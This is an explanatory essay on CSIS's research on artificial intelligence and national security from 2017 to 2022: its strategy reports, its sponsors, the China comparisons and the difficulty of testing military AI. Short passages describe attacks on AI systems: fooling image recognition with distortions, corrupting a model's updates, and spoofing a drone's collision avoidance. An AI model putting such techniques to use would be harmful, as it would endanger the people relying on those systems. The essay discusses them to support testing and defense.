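# CSIS work on artificial intelligence and national security, 2017 to 2022

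## How CSIS came to work on AI, and who did the work

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a think tank, a nonprofit research organization, in Washington that works on foreign policy, defense and technology. It opened in 1962 as part of Georgetown University and became independent in 1987. Think tank staff write reports, testify before Congress and bring officials together with company executives, and many of them move in and out of government jobs. CSIS is bipartisan, and every commission it assembles has a Republican and a Democratic co-chair, according to its *Ethics & Accountability*. It takes no policy positions as an institution, so the arguments in its reports are those of the individual authors.

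Individuals, foundations, companies and governments pay for CSIS's work, often project by project. CSIS publishes a list of donors each year and, according to its *Financial Information* page, names the backers of particular projects on its publication and event pages. These disclosures show who paid for much of its early work on AI.

It is harder to tell how much a sponsor matters. WGBH (2016) described a CSIS study of drone policy in an investigation published with The New York Times. General Atomics, the maker of Predator drones, wanted permission to sell them to more countries. The industry helped fund the study, including tens of thousands of dollars from General Atomics. CSIS invited company representatives and senior officials to confidential meetings, and the agenda of one included "political obstacles to export". The report of February 2014 favored easier exports, and its lead author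 then pressed the recommendations on defense officials and congressional staff. A year later the State Department eased its rules. John Hamre, who had run CSIS since 2000, answered that CSIS does not lobby or represent donors before the government, and the State Department called the change its own considered policy. Nobody proved that the money altered the findings, but a company with a financial interest in the recommendations was included in the discussions. Several of CSIS's AI projects also had sponsors that did business with the government.

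### The setting, 2016 to 2018

Research on AI began in 1956. Interest surged around 2010 because large stores of data, better methods and faster computers all arrived together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a briefing for members of Congress. The leading method was machine learning, which means building software by fitting it to data instead of writing every rule by hand. To make a program that finds trucks in photographs, engineers run thousands of labeled pictures through it, adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, and then test it on new pictures. By contrast, IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through fixed programming and brute force, according to Frierson and Arias (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence Analysis Applications*, a CSIS primer.

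By early 2018, machine learning had produced some striking results. DeepMind's AlphaGo program had defeated Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, and companies had put the first fully driverless cars on public roads. Image and speech recognition had also improved greatly. But each system did only one kind of task. In an example from Frierson and Arias, a program that had learned to pick up a cup had to learn from scratch to pick up a bottle. Specialists called this "narrow AI", and most expected human-level ability across many tasks to be decades away.

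*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) notes that the Obama administration published three reports on AI in 2016, including a national research and development plan. The plan and its companion report covered research, regulation, fairness and safety, according to the Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence*. China's government issued its own plan on July 20, 2017, aiming to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to a Hoover Institution essay, early American steps toward a strategy appear to have increased Beijing's fear of falling behind, and China's rise then strengthened calls for an American strategy.

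On September 1, 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia was not the leading competitor, and Frierson and Arias doubted that it had the money to become one, but the remark mattered as publicity. It moved AI from laboratories and Pentagon basements "to the forefront of international politics", as Michael Horowitz put it in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Washington authors quoted the remark for years.

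The Department of Defense (DOD) was already using machine learning in a war. In April 2017 it launched Project Maven, whose first job was to help analyze drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Analysts were spending hours searching footage for a few useful moments, so the Maven team adapted image-recognition software to flag hostile activity and give them more time for decisions. The Congressional Research Service reported that the team first installed the tools at 10 sites and planned to reach 30 by mid-2018. The technique came from civilian computing. An algorithm that can learn to find cats in YouTube videos can also learn to find suspicious activity in drone footage. Companies were doing most AI development, so DOD had to work out how to buy the technology, adapt it and trust it.

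DOD took longer to set up a central office for that work. In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to DOD's leaders, had recommended "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. DOD had still not acted on this in April 2018. On June 27, 2018, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The center was to get AI tools into use faster, spread them across the department and coordinate scattered projects. It also had the main responsibility for carrying out DOD's new AI strategy, according to Covington (2018), a law firm that advises government contractors. Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) reported that the JAIC was to start its first projects within 90 days and take over Maven.

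Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven, became the center's director. He had held the post for little more than two months when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 2019 (Shanahan 2019). The strategy was classified, and DOD released a public summary only in February 2019, according to Department of Defense testimony. CSIS published both of its main AI reports in 2018, so they advised a department that had only begun to organize itself and had not yet told the public what it planned to do.

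### Three programs with different questions

No CSIS report on AI from 2017 has been found. The earliest work found is testimony that William Carter, deputy director of CSIS's Technology Policy Program, gave to a House Armed Services subcommittee on January 9, 2018. His statement, *Chinese Advances in Emerging Technologies and their Implications for U.S. National Security*, discussed AI alongside cyberattack, anti-satellite weapons and quantum computing.

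Carter built his case on the idea of an "offset", a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's advantage in conventional forces. The United States had offset Soviet forces with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and again from the 1970s with precision munitions, stealth and satellites. In 2014 DOD announced a third attempt, based partly on AI and robotics. Carter argued that this time the rival, China, knew it was in a race. China was investing in the same technologies and had national plans for them, while the United States had no comparable strategy. He called for shared national goals, more public money for long-term research and better use of private companies' inventions. He opposed copying Chinese central planning, which he thought wasted resources and distorted markets.

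Carter called the competition in AI "neck-and-neck" and pointed out that Chinese researchers published more AI papers than researchers in any other country. He also acknowledged that researchers cited American papers more often, which suggests that the number of papers overstated China's position. He compared $7 billion in pledges from two Chinese cities, Xiangtan and Tianjin, with the $1.1 billion that the US government spent on AI research in 2015. But this compares pledges with actual spending, and it leaves out US technology companies, which invested an estimated $20 billion to $30 billion in AI in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service. The figures support Carter's complaint about public research funding better than they support the idea that China was outspending America.

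The subcommittee's chair was receptive, having opened that hearing by calling for a "national level effort" to keep the American lead. Seven weeks later, on March 1, Carter's program launched its call for a national machine intelligence strategy, with support from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, according to the invitation to CSIS's *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States* (2018).

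A more senior CSIS technology scholar, James Andrew Lewis, was less alarmed about the machines. In *Waiting for Skynet* (2018), an essay he first wrote for the National Intelligence Council, he treated AI as a tool like earlier ones. He argued that past automation had made societies richer and created new jobs as it removed old ones, and that stories of machines overpowering people distracted from education, research funding and the sharing of new wealth. He also argued that because people write algorithms, people will decide what algorithms do. This is the weak step in his argument, because in machine learning engineers choose the data and the goal, but training produces the procedure, and its makers may not foresee how it will behave. Lewis allowed that past automation might be a poor guide to AI, but he set the worry aside, partly because those who held it put the danger decades away.

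The second group of researchers came to AI from the defense industry. Andrew Hunter and Lindsey Sheppard focused less on who was ahead than on what an organization needs before AI is useful to it. Their project was funded by Thales USA, the American arm of a French defense and electronics company, according to CSIS's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*. The project held working roundtables on military investment, obstacles to adopting AI, the management of systems already in use and other countries' approaches, and produced the November 2018 report on what military AI depends on. Sheppard later wrote about AI in the Pentagon and in nuclear forces. She had two degrees in aerospace engineering and had spent five years in defense research, where she led work on simulations for testing military technology, according to ITIF's *Lindsey Sheppard*, a speaker's biography.

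Nuclear specialists formed the third group. CSIS's Project on Nuclear Issues, which by CSIS's own account (2025) dates from 2003, exists mainly to develop younger experts in the field. Its interest was in "strategic situational awareness", roughly a government's ability to know what a nuclear-armed rival is doing. In their April 2019 primer Frierson and Arias listed four ways in which AI could help:

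- searching news, social media and other open data for warning signs
- combining readings from different kinds of sensors
- sorting imagery and intercepts so that analysts start with the important items, as Maven did with video
- predicting what an adversary will do next

They worried most about prediction, because a government that trusted a forecast of attack might act first. Because these tools are secret, open to tampering and useful for both civilian and military ends, a rival could also misjudge their purpose, and a crisis could escalate without anyone intending it. The project studied the question for two years with the University of California, Berkeley, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, summarizes the study.

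The three groups were separate but read each other's work. Frierson and Arias cited the defense-industry team's report as a source on the growth of AI investment and the difficulty of moving a system from one task to another.

### A task force, then a center

In 2020 CSIS assembled a Technology and Intelligence Task Force, made up largely of former senior officials, to work out what American intelligence agencies should do with AI. Its final report, *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*, came out in January 2021 with more than 100 recommendations. The members thought that the technology was ready for many uses and that the agencies' culture was the main obstacle, because officers trusted secret sources over public ones and avoided risk. When a policymaker asked a question, agencies tended to go straight to a satellite, an intercept or a human source. The task force wanted them first to search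 what they already held and what was publicly available, using AI to handle the volume, and to keep the expensive and dangerous methods for whatever remained unanswered. It also recommended automatic tasking of sensors, a CIA team to test AI on open sources, and a technology investment fund. It addressed its leading proposals to the next director of national intelligence, a post that went to Avril Haines, who had co-chaired the task force until July 2020. Booz Allen Hamilton, Rebellion Defense, Redhorse and TRSS sponsored the project. The task force drew on dozens of interviews and briefings, some of them from companies such as Palantir, Microsoft and Anduril that had technology to sell. Those companies' claims about what was ready for use needed independent testing before an agency relied on them.

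CSIS gave AI its own project the following year. On April 14, 2022, CSIS (2022) announced that Gregory Allen, formerly director of strategy and policy at the JAIC, had joined to lead a new AI Governance Project. The project was part of the Strategic Technologies Program, which Lewis directed. Allen had overseen the development and execution of DOD's AI strategy, so he had inside knowledge of the department that earlier CSIS authors had been advising.

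On April 3, 2023, CSIS opened the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, with Allen as its founding director. Romesh Wadhwani, a CSIS trustee who had founded and led software and AI companies, committed $5 million to it, according to CSIS (2023).

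## The March 2018 call for a national machine intelligence strategy

In March 2018, five years before the Wadhwani Center opened, CSIS's Technology Policy Program published *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States* with the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. The paper compared AI to the space race, as a contest that would shape the balance of power for decades, and called for a single, coordinated federal plan to compete.

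The March 2018 report used the term "machine intelligence", or MI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Co-author Josh Elliot, who directed machine intelligence work at Booz Allen, wanted to calm the talk around the technology. "AI often connotes 'killer robots,'" he said in an interview for Defense One's *Needed*. According to AIwire's *Report Calls for U.S. AI Strategy Based on Trust*, MI meant machines performing tasks that normally need human intelligence. Elliot described it more gently in the interview, as machines helping people with a specific task. The new term changed the tone more than the subject, because the report also discussed machines that kill.

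### From the economy to military power

An extract in ThePrint's *Artificial intelligence-based warfare is the new space race among nations* sets out the reasoning, beginning with the economic case. The authors expected the countries that invent uses for MI and spread them through ordinary industries such as manufacturing, health care and retail to become wealthier. The American technology sector already accounted for 7.5 percent of the country's output and more than 7 million jobs.

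Falling behind in MI would also weaken American influence abroad. Eight of the world's top ten technology companies were American and reached almost every consumer. "A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States" argued that this reach helped spread American values and gave the country unusual power in cyberspace. Both the Chinese army and DOD expected MI to drive the next generation of weapons, so a country that fell behind in the technology would eventually fall behind militarily. Other governments were already making plans, and Elliot told Defense One that the Obama administration's 2016 research plan had "kind of gone stale". CSIS proposed a coordinated strategy for research, industrial specialization and the technology's effects on society.

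The paper's evidence supports the importance of AI better than it supports the need for a national strategy. American companies had reached their commanding position without one, and a reader could take the same figures as a reason to leave the companies alone. To justify a national plan, the paper needed to show that companies neglect things the country needs, and its recommendations do this better than its talk of a race.

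The premise of an AI race has lasted. According to CSIS's later essay *AI and Grand Strategy*, President Trump's second-term security strategy treats AI as the deciding factor in future military strength. The essay asks whether AI might reward restraint instead.

### Machine speed, autonomous weapons and small groups

Armed forces were investing in drone swarms, self-driving supply convoys and remote medical care. The paper suggested that machine intelligence might change command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces, even more. Software could devise strategies that no officer had tried, anticipate an enemy's tactics, speed up the collection and analysis of intelligence, and coordinate many scattered units.

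As machines make more of the decisions at this speed, the paper warned, "human thinkers may be unable to keep up". A commander with a few seconds to consider a machine's plan can accept or refuse it but can hardly check it. Taking the time to check could mean losing to an enemy who does not wait. Human control could therefore weaken even if a person still fires every weapon.

Most of the policy debate, however, was about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human controlling each attack. In the paper's account, opponents feared the long-term consequences of building machines to kill, including loss of control and mass killing by malicious users. Supporters hoped to take soldiers out of the most dangerous situations and to reduce the harm that human bias and misperception cause in combat. Russia and China had a further motive, since weapons that fight and adapt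 at machine speed might overturn America's traditional military advantage.

Elliot advised caution, telling Defense One that the military should for now use MI for narrow and often tedious analysis. His colleague Graham Gilmer said that early uses such as Project Maven, DOD's drone-video program, were "not even close to pulling the trigger".

The paper also warned that commercial development would make capable systems cheap and widely available, and that small non-state groups might use them, as they had used hacking, to do damage out of proportion to their size. One example was counterfeit audio and video. Adobe had demonstrated software that, according to the paper, could copy a person's voice from ten minutes of recordings.

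### What the government should do

The authors first called for federal funding of long-term, risky research, because companies have little incentive to pay for work that may fail or take many years to earn anything. Elliot suggested funding a joint government and industry research group through two DOD bodies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, and university research through the National Science Foundation.

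*A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States* also described a shortage of workers. Because American and Chinese companies were competing for the same computer scientists, it proposed more computer science education and training in programming and model building.

The report made two recommendations about data. It called for government agencies to release more of their records while protecting people's privacy, because machine learning needs many examples and agencies hold records that a small company could never collect. It also called for data quality standards, since models trained on faulty records will give faulty answers.

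Their last request was for federal leadership on safety, ethics and control. The government would lead in writing standards and would work with companies on methods of testing and certification, so that someone could confirm that a system met them. The reason was public trust. AIwire lists the cases they cited:

- British authorities had censured Google's DeepMind in 2017 for mishandling patient records.
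- Observers had tied automated trading to sudden stock market crashes.
- Fake social media accounts used to disrupt elections might become almost impossible to tell from real people.

The report also identified safety and legal risks in systems that nobody could explain, especially in medical diagnosis and credit scoring. It called for rules made "in partnership with industry, not in opposition to it".

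Certification is the most concrete of these ideas and probably the hardest to carry out, because an AI system can pass a test and still fail in conditions the testers did not try.

### Were the warnings overblown?

The paper says that "apocalyptic warnings voiced by some in the tech community are overblown", and in the same sentence names privacy, bias, and "system safety and control" as real challenges. This was a reasonable view of the machines of 2018, which did one kind of task each. But as machines improve, it becomes harder to dismiss the warnings while treating control as a real challenge. A program that sorts photographs does little harm if people lose control of it, but one that can write software, break into computers and act on its own could do a great deal.

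By late 2026 the government had taken up the practical half of the argument. On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an AI safety accord with voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The White House was also considering making the framework binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

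The accord had no dates until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, covers that meeting. By December 31, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing the December deadline.

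The accord, which came eight years later, resembles a weaker version of the partnership proposed in the CSIS paper. The paper called for the government to lead on standards and help develop certification. Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors, who have a reason to be lenient because the companies can replace them.

The 2018 CSIS paper was right to put control on the government's list, but it dismissed the extreme version of the problem too confidently. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, calling for the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures don't prove that a catastrophe is coming, but they show that the leaders of the main AI companies came to share a worry that the paper attributed to "some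 in the tech community" and set aside.

### Who wrote it and who paid

CSIS's web page for the report lists four authors. William Crumpler worked for CSIS. Elliot, Emma Kinnucan and Kirsten Lloyd worked for Booz Allen, which also paid for the project. The list omits William Carter, the deputy director of the program, although he was the first speaker listed for CSIS's launch event.

The omission is probably an error on the website. *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI* (2019), a later study by Carter and Crumpler, lists Carter first on its title page, but CSIS's web page for it credits only Crumpler. Carter was therefore very likely an author of the 2018 report too. Even if he was, three of the five authors worked for the sponsor.

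Booz Allen sold technology services to the government, so it stood to gain from a national program of research, data work, testing and certification. The report's term "machine intelligence" also matched the firm's business, since Elliot was its director of machine intelligence. Three of the five launch speakers worked for companies that sold AI technology. Elliot and Kinnucan were from Booz Allen, and Ned Finkle was from NVIDIA, whose chips run AI systems. The other two were Carter and Ken Anderson, a law professor at American University. The commercial interest was still visible in a presentation by Booz Allen Hamilton (2021), which advertised the firm's AI work and included a federal commission's appeal for a national technology strategy on a slide headed "Call to Action".

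Booz Allen's sponsorship does not make the recommendations wrong. Better schools and open data would help its competitors as much as Booz Allen, and people it did not fund were asking for much the same things. The sponsorship matters more for judgments a reader cannot easily check, such as how far to trust industry as a partner in writing rules and how seriously to take the direst warnings about AI. On both questions, the paper's positions suit a company that sells AI.

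### A crowded field

The report's influence is difficult to show because so many people were making similar proposals. Representative Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, was already holding hearings on how federal agencies could adopt AI. Officials from DARPA and other agencies told his subcommittee that they wanted more research money, wider access to government data and better technical education. Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and more than 30 other countries and regions had followed by December 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

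Two weeks after the CSIS launch, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, announced a task force on AI and national security. Its co-chair Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, made the same comparison with the space race but went further. In CNAS's *Transcript* (2018), he said America had answered the Soviet challenge by creating a space agency and should now have a national AI agency. The task force also included a member from industry, Amir Husain, who ran an AI company that worked for the Air Force.

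In February 2019 President Trump signed the Executive Order on Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence. Its calls for research, technical standards, worker training and international cooperation overlapped with much of the CSIS list, but also with the 2016 plan and the testimony to Hurd. No available evidence ties the order to CSIS in particular. As late as December 2018, *Why the United States Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (New, 2018) was still arguing from scratch for a strategy. The CSIS report probably lent further credibility to a growing consensus.

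CNAS followed the order with a more detailed plan, *The American AI Century* (2019), which set a target of $25 billion a year in federal AI research by 2025, about five times the roughly $5 billion then planned for defense and civilian work together. CNAS criticized the order for setting no budget targets. It also proposed more visas for skilled workers and joint controls with allies on exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The debate over what a national strategy should contain was still open in November 2025, when Mazarr and Agachi compared six model strategies in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*.

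### Checking the rival

Much of the case for a national strategy depended on China's progress, which American policymakers knew mostly through statistics and official boasts. Carter and Crumpler examined that progress more closely in September 2019. They compared public figures on research, startups and business use of AI in China and the West. On four trips to China over 18 months, they also visited facilities and interviewed engineers, investors, officials and company leaders. Outside China, they spoke to Western executives who competed with Chinese firms.

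Chinese makers of facial recognition software praised their own products, but many said privately in interviews that their Chinese competitors were behind the Americans.

The study finds that China has made uneven progress toward its own four goals: leadership in basic research, leadership in applied products, a dominant AI industry, and more efficient traditional businesses.

| Measure | China | United States |
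|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, by a Chinese government estimate | over 18,000 | over 28,000 |
| Citation-based research rating, 2018 | 236 | 465 |
| Papers accepted at a major AI conference (AAAI), 2018 | 265 | 268 |
| Patents kept up for more than five years | 37% | 85.6% |
| Money raised by AI startups, 2017 | $4.9 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Predicted spending on software by organizations, 2018 | $23 billion | $295 billion |

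China produced plenty of talent but struggled to keep it. A quarter of the authors at NeurIPS 2018, a leading AI conference, were born in China, but fewer than a third of them worked or studied there. China's startup boom was also fragile. In the first half of 2018, private investment fell to less than a third of the American level, and more than 90 percent of the funded startups were losing money.

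Carter and Crumpler thought China faced the most difficulty in ordinary industry, because many factories had not yet computerized their operations, official data were often manipulated, and the government released little of its data. They concluded that the United States still led, but that China was closing the gap quickly and could lead by 2030.

Their comparison of public spending is less reliable. They compared less than $5 billion in American federal research money in 2019 with plans by Shanghai and Tianjin to invest $15 billion and $16 billion. Those plans covered whole industries and averaged about $3 billion a year for the two cities together over ten years. Carter had made a similar comparison in his 2018 testimony. Three months after the study appeared, CSET's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019) reported an estimate by Zachary Arnold and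 Ashwin Acharya of Georgetown University that China's public spending on AI research in 2018 was of the same order of magnitude as planned American spending.

The policy advice had moved away from the space race comparison. Carter and Crumpler argued that AI was not a zero-sum contest, since American universities depended on Chinese students and companies in each country invested in the other. They accused China of stealing technology and supported limits on exports with direct military uses, but they thought Washington was putting more effort into holding China back than into American research. The study's backers included Microsoft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members had business reasons to want open trade with China.

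They approved of the themes of the February 2019 order but said the administration had done little to carry it out, and was cutting science and education budgets and restricting visas for the skilled people the order was supposed to attract. They also wrote that "perhaps the greatest risk to the U.S. AI ecosystem is public fear", and urged policymakers to build trust by managing real risks without needless regulation.

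## The November 2018 report on what military AI depends on

On November 5, 2018, eight months after the call for a national strategy, CSIS's defense-industry researchers published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security: The Importance of the AI Ecosystem*. The report addressed a more practical problem. A country can lead the world in AI research and still have armed forces that get little from it, if their data are a mess and nobody on the staff can judge what a program produces. Andrew Hunter and Lindsey Sheppard wrote the report with Robert Karlen, a research intern, and Leonardo Balieiro.

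The team's working roundtables were a good way to find obstacles that no public statistic would show. An engineer who has spent a year trying to get data off a classified network knows what stopped her. But a roundtable can't establish how common an obstacle is, or whether a project would have succeeded without it. That requires comparing projects that had good data and trained staff with similar projects that did not.

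The sponsor, Thales USA, had an interest in the subject. Thales called the report independent, and its American chief executive, Alan Pellegrini, said that supporting it "helps enhance our engagement in the discussion". Some of the recommendations suited the company, since faster clearances help contractors and cooperation with allies helps the American arm of a French firm. The main message suited a seller of AI less well, because it implied that customers who bought only algorithms would be disappointed.

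### The ecosystem and the debt

Hunter and Sheppard argued that excitement about algorithms had drawn attention away from everything the algorithms need, which they called the AI ecosystem: skilled people, usable data and computing, trust and security, and money and policy. CSIS described most public and private organizations as "woefully underinvested" in this ecosystem and said they would have to make up the shortfall "up-front", before AI could work.

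The idea comes from software engineering, where technical debt means work that somebody has postponed and will have to do later, usually for more money. For example, an air base might save money every year by keeping its repair records in three incompatible systems instead of merging them. If it later wants a program to predict which engine parts will fail, somebody must first combine the records, settle on one name for each part and fill in missing entries.

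Project Maven had avoided much of this. Sheppard pointed out in an early 2019 article in The Hill, *AI is a national security priority*, that Maven already had a large store of video when image recognition became good enough to use. An office without such a store could not expect to repeat Maven's success by buying the same software.

The weak part of the argument is the term "up-front", which suggests that an organization pays only once. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, described "massive ongoing maintenance costs" in systems already in use. A machine learning model combines all its inputs, so a change in one, such as a new camera, can alter how much weight the others should carry. A military that cleaned up its data and then cut the budget would soon accumulate technical debt again.

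### Five groups of findings

Thales published a summary that sorts the findings under trust, security, people, digital capability and policy.

Hunter and Sheppard wrote that how well users need to understand a program's workings before trusting it depends on its use. Users don't need to know how a program decides when to suggest ordering spare parts, since a bad suggestion does little harm and is soon noticed. A program that proposes targets needs much closer inspection. Users must also be able to trust the data and the results, because a sound algorithm can learn the wrong thing. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, mention an image system that "learned" to tell American from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. Such a system could score well on more pictures from the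 same collection and still be useless in the field. Users also had to know how an enemy could deceive a system with false inputs. Sheppard gave the example of image recognition, which can be fooled by slight distortions of a picture.

A model needs fresh data and regular updates to stay useful, but an attacker can corrupt either. Closing the model off completely to protect it would leave it out of date. The report therefore called for balancing development, operations and security, and for making people throughout an organization responsible for cybersecurity. Autonomous machines are also vulnerable to new kinds of attack. Haugh and colleagues describe one in which an enemy repeatedly triggers a drone's collision-avoidance routine by creating the illusion of a nearby object, a trick that might work less well on a human pilot.

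The findings on people called for technical training combined with knowledge of the job. Finding camouflaged missile launchers, for example, takes both an intelligence analyst who knows what they look like and a data scientist who knows why the model keeps missing them. Early results would be poor, and users would have to improve them through repeated trials. Sheppard went further at a panel in May 2019, saying organizations fail at AI unless they change their entire culture. According to Hudson Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2019), she objected to a special operations official's remark that "we need to let the nerds get promoted", because it suggested the organization did not yet value their skills. The promotion problem was real, but Maven had made progress inside a department whose culture had hardly changed. Sheppard herself had credited small "incubator" teams with the government's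 early successes.

Digital capability means the databases and connections that bring information together, from headquarters to troops in the field. Ryan Lewis of CosmiQ Works, a laboratory that uses machine learning to extract maps from satellite images, said at the report's launch that early decisions can limit what an organization learns later (INFORMS, *Nurturing Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). How data is labeled affects which questions researchers can answer with it. If labelers mark every structure only as a building, nobody can use those labels to train a model to find hospitals.

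The policy findings began with ethical rules and standards for using AI, then turned to the government's own habits.

### What the government should change

Hunter and Sheppard wanted the government to reform hiring and security clearances, for contractors' staff as well as its own, since a specialist who cannot start work will probably take another job. They also wanted budgets that suit software. The Pentagon was used to developing hardware, buying it and then maintaining it, but software changes over weeks and months. A team that discovers its model fails in snow needs money right away to retrain it.

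The report advised buyers to "spread bets" by using small and medium-sized data science firms as well as the technology and defense giants. AI was at an early stage and each problem needed its own solution, so nobody could know where the breakthroughs would come from. Hunter said in an interview shortly after the launch panel that people should not limit their imaginations to the machine learning of the day.

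Hunter and Sheppard agreed with the March report that public money should go to research that companies were unlikely to fund. MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that six companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, dominated American investment in AI research and development. That investment far exceeded spending by the defense, intelligence and homeland security agencies. The government could not outspend the companies, but it could pay for tools to explain, check and secure AI systems, since an army cannot tolerate some errors that an online shop can.

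Finally, the report recommended that the government protect AI companies in the United States and partner nations from attacks and from "detrimental investment", such as a rival buying into a startup to get its technology. It also advised working first with allies that already shared the government's goals, equipment and data agreements, then with others. But strict screening of foreign money can hurt small firms, which need investors and which the advice on spreading bets was meant to help.

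### Thirty million artillery rounds

The hardest item on the list was reliability. David Sparrow, a physicist by training who worked on military testing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises DOD, explained why at the launch. If the army wants artillery rounds that fail less than once in 10 million shots, it can't confirm that failure rate by firing them.

If each round fails independently with probability p, the chance of firing n rounds without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 10 million, testers need a run of successes so long that rounds right at the limit would produce it no more than 5 percent of the time:

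(1 − 1/10,000,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≈ 3 × 10,000,000, or about 30 million rounds. Firing them at one per second, day and night, would take almost a year. Ten million rounds without a failure would give only 63 percent confidence, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million rounds.

Engineers get around this with theory. The American safety standard for fuzes, *MIL-STD-1316E*, allows no more than one safety failure in a million fuzes before arming begins, and requires verification "to the extent practical by test and analysis". For the analysis, engineers diagram the faults that could arm a fuze too soon and confirm that no single fault is enough, a method set out in *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024). If a fuze has two independent locks and each fails once in 2,500 times, both will fail together only once in 6.25 million. Testers can check each lock with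 about 7,500 failure-free trials. Engineers use physics to explain what opens each lock, why one fault should not defeat both, and which temperatures and shocks strain them most.

Sparrow said of this kind of knowledge, "We don't have a theory like that for AI". He had given the reasons a few months earlier in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), which argues that an autonomous machine can face so many combinations of inputs, memories and missions that testers could never try even a representative sample. Random sampling fails because nobody knows how often each situation will arise in use, even before an enemy starts looking for situations the machine handles badly. So 30 million successful trials of a military robot would prove less than 30 million successful shots, unless the trials resembled the war in which it was later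 used.

Testers also cannot safely assume that a machine learning system will work in conditions that fall between those they tested. A shell that works at 20 degrees and at 30 will very likely work at 25, but machine learning systems often show "chaotic changes in response to small input variations", according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. Drones with the same software and training are likely to share the same flaw, whereas one bad shell may be the only one in its batch. Sparrow and colleagues warned that a whole force could fail at once.

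Simple automation, such as anti-lock brakes, does not have these problems, because it responds to a few measurements in predictable ways. For harder cases, Haugh and colleagues reviewed several partial remedies. Developers can prove mathematically that software has a particular property, for example that a weapon can't fire while its turret is turning. They can build instruments that record what happens inside the system, or add a monitor that intervenes when the system is about to do something dangerous. Testers can also search for failures. One prototype, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, runs the software in a virtual world, searches for conditions in which it performs badly, and uses the results to choose physical tests. Searching for failures this way is the nearest substitute for the missing theory, though failures may remain even when a search finds no more.

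Sparrow proposed a much more aggressive program of experiments during development. Progress since then has been slow. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, said after he retired that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or other software that needs continuous updating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Updates increase the amount of testing needed, since trials of one version are only partial evidence about the next. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) still found it critical to establish rigorous methods, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still described removing human operators as a source of new challenges.

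### Secrecy, privacy and China's data

INFORMS also reported Hunter's fear that the United States might be "on the wrong side of the openness issue" with data. American agencies keep classified data in separate, closely guarded collections, so developers cannot combine them to train a model. The United States also protects privacy more strictly than China, where, in Hunter's account, the government owns all the data and can combine it as it likes.

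In 2019 the Center for Data Innovation partly agreed with this view, judging China ahead in data and AI adoption. But it put the United States ahead in talent, research, development and hardware, and gave it the higher overall score, 44.2 points to 32.3. Hunter himself acknowledged that American companies collect an astonishing amount of personal information.

Owning data also doesn't guarantee that the data are useful. Carter and Crumpler found in 2019 that official Chinese data were often manipulated. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), a study of AI in China, still lists "the relatively low quality and diversity of the data" among the country's main gaps, although it credits the government with giving developers access to data. Quantity matters even less when the data are about the wrong subject, since millions of street-camera pictures do little to help a navy recognize a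 submarine.

Hunter's complaint is stronger about secrecy than about privacy. Two agencies can share sonar recordings without exposing anyone's medical history. The main risk of sharing is that more people get access and a single breach reveals more, which the report warned about in its findings on security.

### The premise that did not last

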